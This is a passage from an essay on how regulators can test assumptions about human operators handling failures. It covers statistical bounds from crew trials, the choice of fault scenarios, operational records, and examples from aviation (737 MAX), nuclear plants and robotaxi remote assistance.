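In a human-in-the-loop trial, real operators handle failures on a simulator or on the real system. Suppose that *n* crews each face the same failure once and all of them succeed. Their true failure rate, *p*, could still be well above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of *n* successes would happen only 5% of the time:

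$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Crews tested, all successful | The true failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one of the 20 crews fails, the upper bound rises from 14% to about 22%.

If approval required 299 successes in a row, a design with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only 5% of the time, and even a design with a rate of 0.1% would fail the test about a quarter of the time. An applicant who wants a fair chance of passing needs a larger trial that allows a few failures.

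Small trials are much better at exposing a bad assumption than at confirming a good one. If half of all crews would fail, a trial with five crews has a 97% chance of including at least one failure. If one crew in ten would fail, a trial with 20 crews has an 88% chance of including at least one. Two of the three 737 MAX crews who faced a false sensor reading crashed, so a small trial that reproduced all the alerts might well have revealed the problem.

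The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty crews flying 15 scenarios each produce 300 runs, but the trial samples only 20 crews. If one crew in 50 has a dangerous habit, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 has it, however many scenarios they fly.

### Which crews and which faults

Participants in a trial usually expect something to go wrong, as in the ethylene-plant experiment. A company could instead introduce the failure without warning during a routine training session and count only each crew's first encounter with it. Every run would then need a new crew, but the trial would measure whether people notice the problem as well as whether they can deal with it.

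In *A Summary of Results from Technologies for Aircraft State Awareness Safety Enhancement*, Feary, Mumaw and Billman examined 28 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost track of the aircraft's attitude or energy, to find where the sequence from alert to recovery broke down. In 20 of them, it broke down at the first step, when an alert should have drawn the crew's attention to the hazard. In seven, it broke down when the crew had to understand the problem or choose an action, and in only one because the crew carried out the right action badly.

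A trial in which the pilots already know which failure they have would skip the steps at which 27 of these 28 events went wrong. It would also miss cases in which no alert sounded. Across the 28 events, Feary and colleagues counted 16 hazards without an alert and ten with an alert that the crew did not detect. The trial therefore has to use the real alerting system and include hazards that trigger no alert.

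Crews in a trial should also resemble the crews who will do the job. Suppose that 90% of crews are well trained and fail 1% of the time, while the rest are poorly trained and fail half the time. The overall failure rate is about 6%. If a manufacturer tests 20 well-trained crews once each, there is an 82% chance that all of them succeed and the problem stays hidden. If it picks 20 crews at random, that chance falls to 30%.

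Somebody also has to choose which faults to combine in a test, because a system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 possible pairs. Feary and colleagues discuss conditions that can make a scenario more demanding, such as time pressure, distraction, one problem masking another, and "garden path" situations, where early signs point to the wrong explanation. Scenarios built around these conditions are more likely to expose a weakness than scenarios chosen at random.

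However, an applicant who picks every scenario can avoid the awkward ones, perhaps without meaning to. The regulator could add randomly drawn pairs of faults once the design is final. By the same arithmetic as before, if crews cope with 29 random pairs, then probably fewer than about one in ten of all pairs would cause trouble. This holds only if a single run would reveal the trouble, so the test can help find neglected combinations but can't prove that the system is safe.

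### Records from operation

Alarm logs show how often operators face a flood of alarms and how quickly they acknowledge each one, but not whether they understood the cause. Incident reports describe failures in detail but omit most successes. Feary and colleagues found no public figures on how often pilots recover from the hazards they studied, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their 28 events. An industry safety team had used recorded flight data to count how often some of these situations occur on American flights, but had not published the numbers. A regulator could ask for such counts.

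For a fleet, the most useful record is probably the log of requests for help, showing when each request arrived, when someone answered it and when the vehicle moved. Reviewers should look at the worst ten minutes as well as the average. A good record may still only mean the fleet has been lucky. If a citywide blackout happens once every five years on average, a three-year record has a 55% chance of not including one.

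A company can get the missing evidence from a drill. It could replay a day's requests to its remote staff at several times the normal rate, or have hundreds of parked cars send help requests in the same minute. The rehearsals with city agencies that San Francisco proposed could provide similar evidence. The records exist only once a system is running, so they are most useful for deciding whether to approve a larger fleet.

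### What regulators could require

The FAA could much more easily re-examine its assumptions about pilots, as the NTSB asked, if manufacturers kept a written register of those assumptions. Each entry could name a failure, all the signals it produces, the expected response, the time available and the evidence, and should also give the conditions under which the assumption holds. For Waymo's confirmation checks, an entry might have stated how quickly staff would answer and the highest rate of requests they could handle at that speed. Anyone who compared that rate with the number of its cars in San Francisco would have had reason to ask what would happen in a blackout.

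The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that a fault can produce. To test this, a trial has to simulate the fault itself and let its effects spread to all the displays. This takes more work than reproducing one effect, such as a moving stabiliser, because the simulator has to model how the aircraft's computers use a false reading. But the test then depends less on the manufacturer's ideas about which alerts matter.

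Regulators could limit how much credit a safety analysis gives to a human response. British inspectors already do this for ordinary alarms, allowing credit for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Trial statistics give some support for a limit near that level, because an applicant can demonstrate a failure rate below one in ten with 29 successful crews but needs 299 to demonstrate a rate below one in 100. An applicant who wanted more credit could run the larger trial.

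If the same limit applied in aviation, a failure that is catastrophic unless the crew respond correctly could occur no more than once in 100 million flight hours, a thousandth of the rate allowed for a "major" failure. Designers would find that very hard to achieve with a single sensor.

Some nuclear analysts set a similar limit, a minimum value for the combined probability of several human errors, because multiplying small probabilities soon gives an absurdly small one. A very low result was meant to prompt a search for overlooked dependence between the errors, but analysts have often treated the minimum as an absolute rule. Numerical limits have this weakness because people may stop thinking once they have met them.

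Assumptions about what the operator will do matter less if the system stays safe when nobody responds, as NuScale claims its reactors do. Safety without a response is also easier to test, because no participants are needed. Engineers can simulate thousands of fault combinations with no operator action, list the ones that become unsafe within, say, ten minutes, and concentrate trials with people on those. The list will always be long for some systems, such as aircraft, which can't simply stop in mid-air.

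An approval should also lapse when the conditions behind it change. Cummings and Koopman proposed extra permit requirements for robotaxi fleets above a certain size. The number of vehicles per assistant, the peak queue length, and changes to the interface would also be useful triggers. The burden of review need not grow in proportion to the fleet. A review at every doubling would mean five reviews as a fleet grew from 100 vehicles to 3,200.

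### Cost, endless combinations and new faults

Trials are expensive. Testing one failure with 299 two-pilot crews for four hours each would take 598 pilots and almost 1,200 simulator hours, which would be unreasonable for most assumptions. Twenty crews would need only 80 hours and would probably expose an assumption that was badly wrong. Regulators could reserve trials for assumptions that change a hazard classification or are the only protection between one fault and a fatal accident, and accept analysts' estimates for many of the others. A small company may still find this too expensive, which is a reason to let companies share scenarios and simulators, but not to assume that its operators will cope.

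Applicants can also object that a regulator can always think of another combination of failures. The objection is fair if the regulator keeps adding scenarios until something fails. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing in advance how many combinations to test and how to draw them.

Engineers can also group faults by the response each one needs. If 100 faults call for only ten different responses, they have 45 pairs of responses to test instead of 4,950 pairs of faults. Grouping works poorly for faults that hide each other, as the two broken gates in the adder did. Engineers have to look for those separately, and diagnostic software that does not assume a single fault can help.

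The objection to adding automation is harder to answer, because MCAS was automation that Boeing had added to correct a problem. Extra warnings can also cause trouble. Feary and colleagues found that alerts for hazards such as low airspeed had been added to cockpits piecemeal, whereas most aircraft integrate their alerts for system failures.

Suppose a dangerous condition arises in a plant once a year and operators miss it one time in ten, causing an accident about every ten years. The company adds an automatic shut-off that catches nine in ten of the cases the operators miss, which should reduce accidents to one in a hundred years. But suppose the shut-off also acts wrongly once a year, causing an accident unless the operators correct it. If they fail to correct it one time in ten, the plant will have an accident about every nine years, slightly more often than before.

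The calculation gives a very different result if a false shut-off only stops production, because nobody has to correct it in a hurry. Designers should therefore prefer automation whose mistakes are harmless, and simple physical protections where these are enough. When a false action would be dangerous, the applicant should have to test crews on that false action, with all its alerts, before claiming that the automation makes the system safer.
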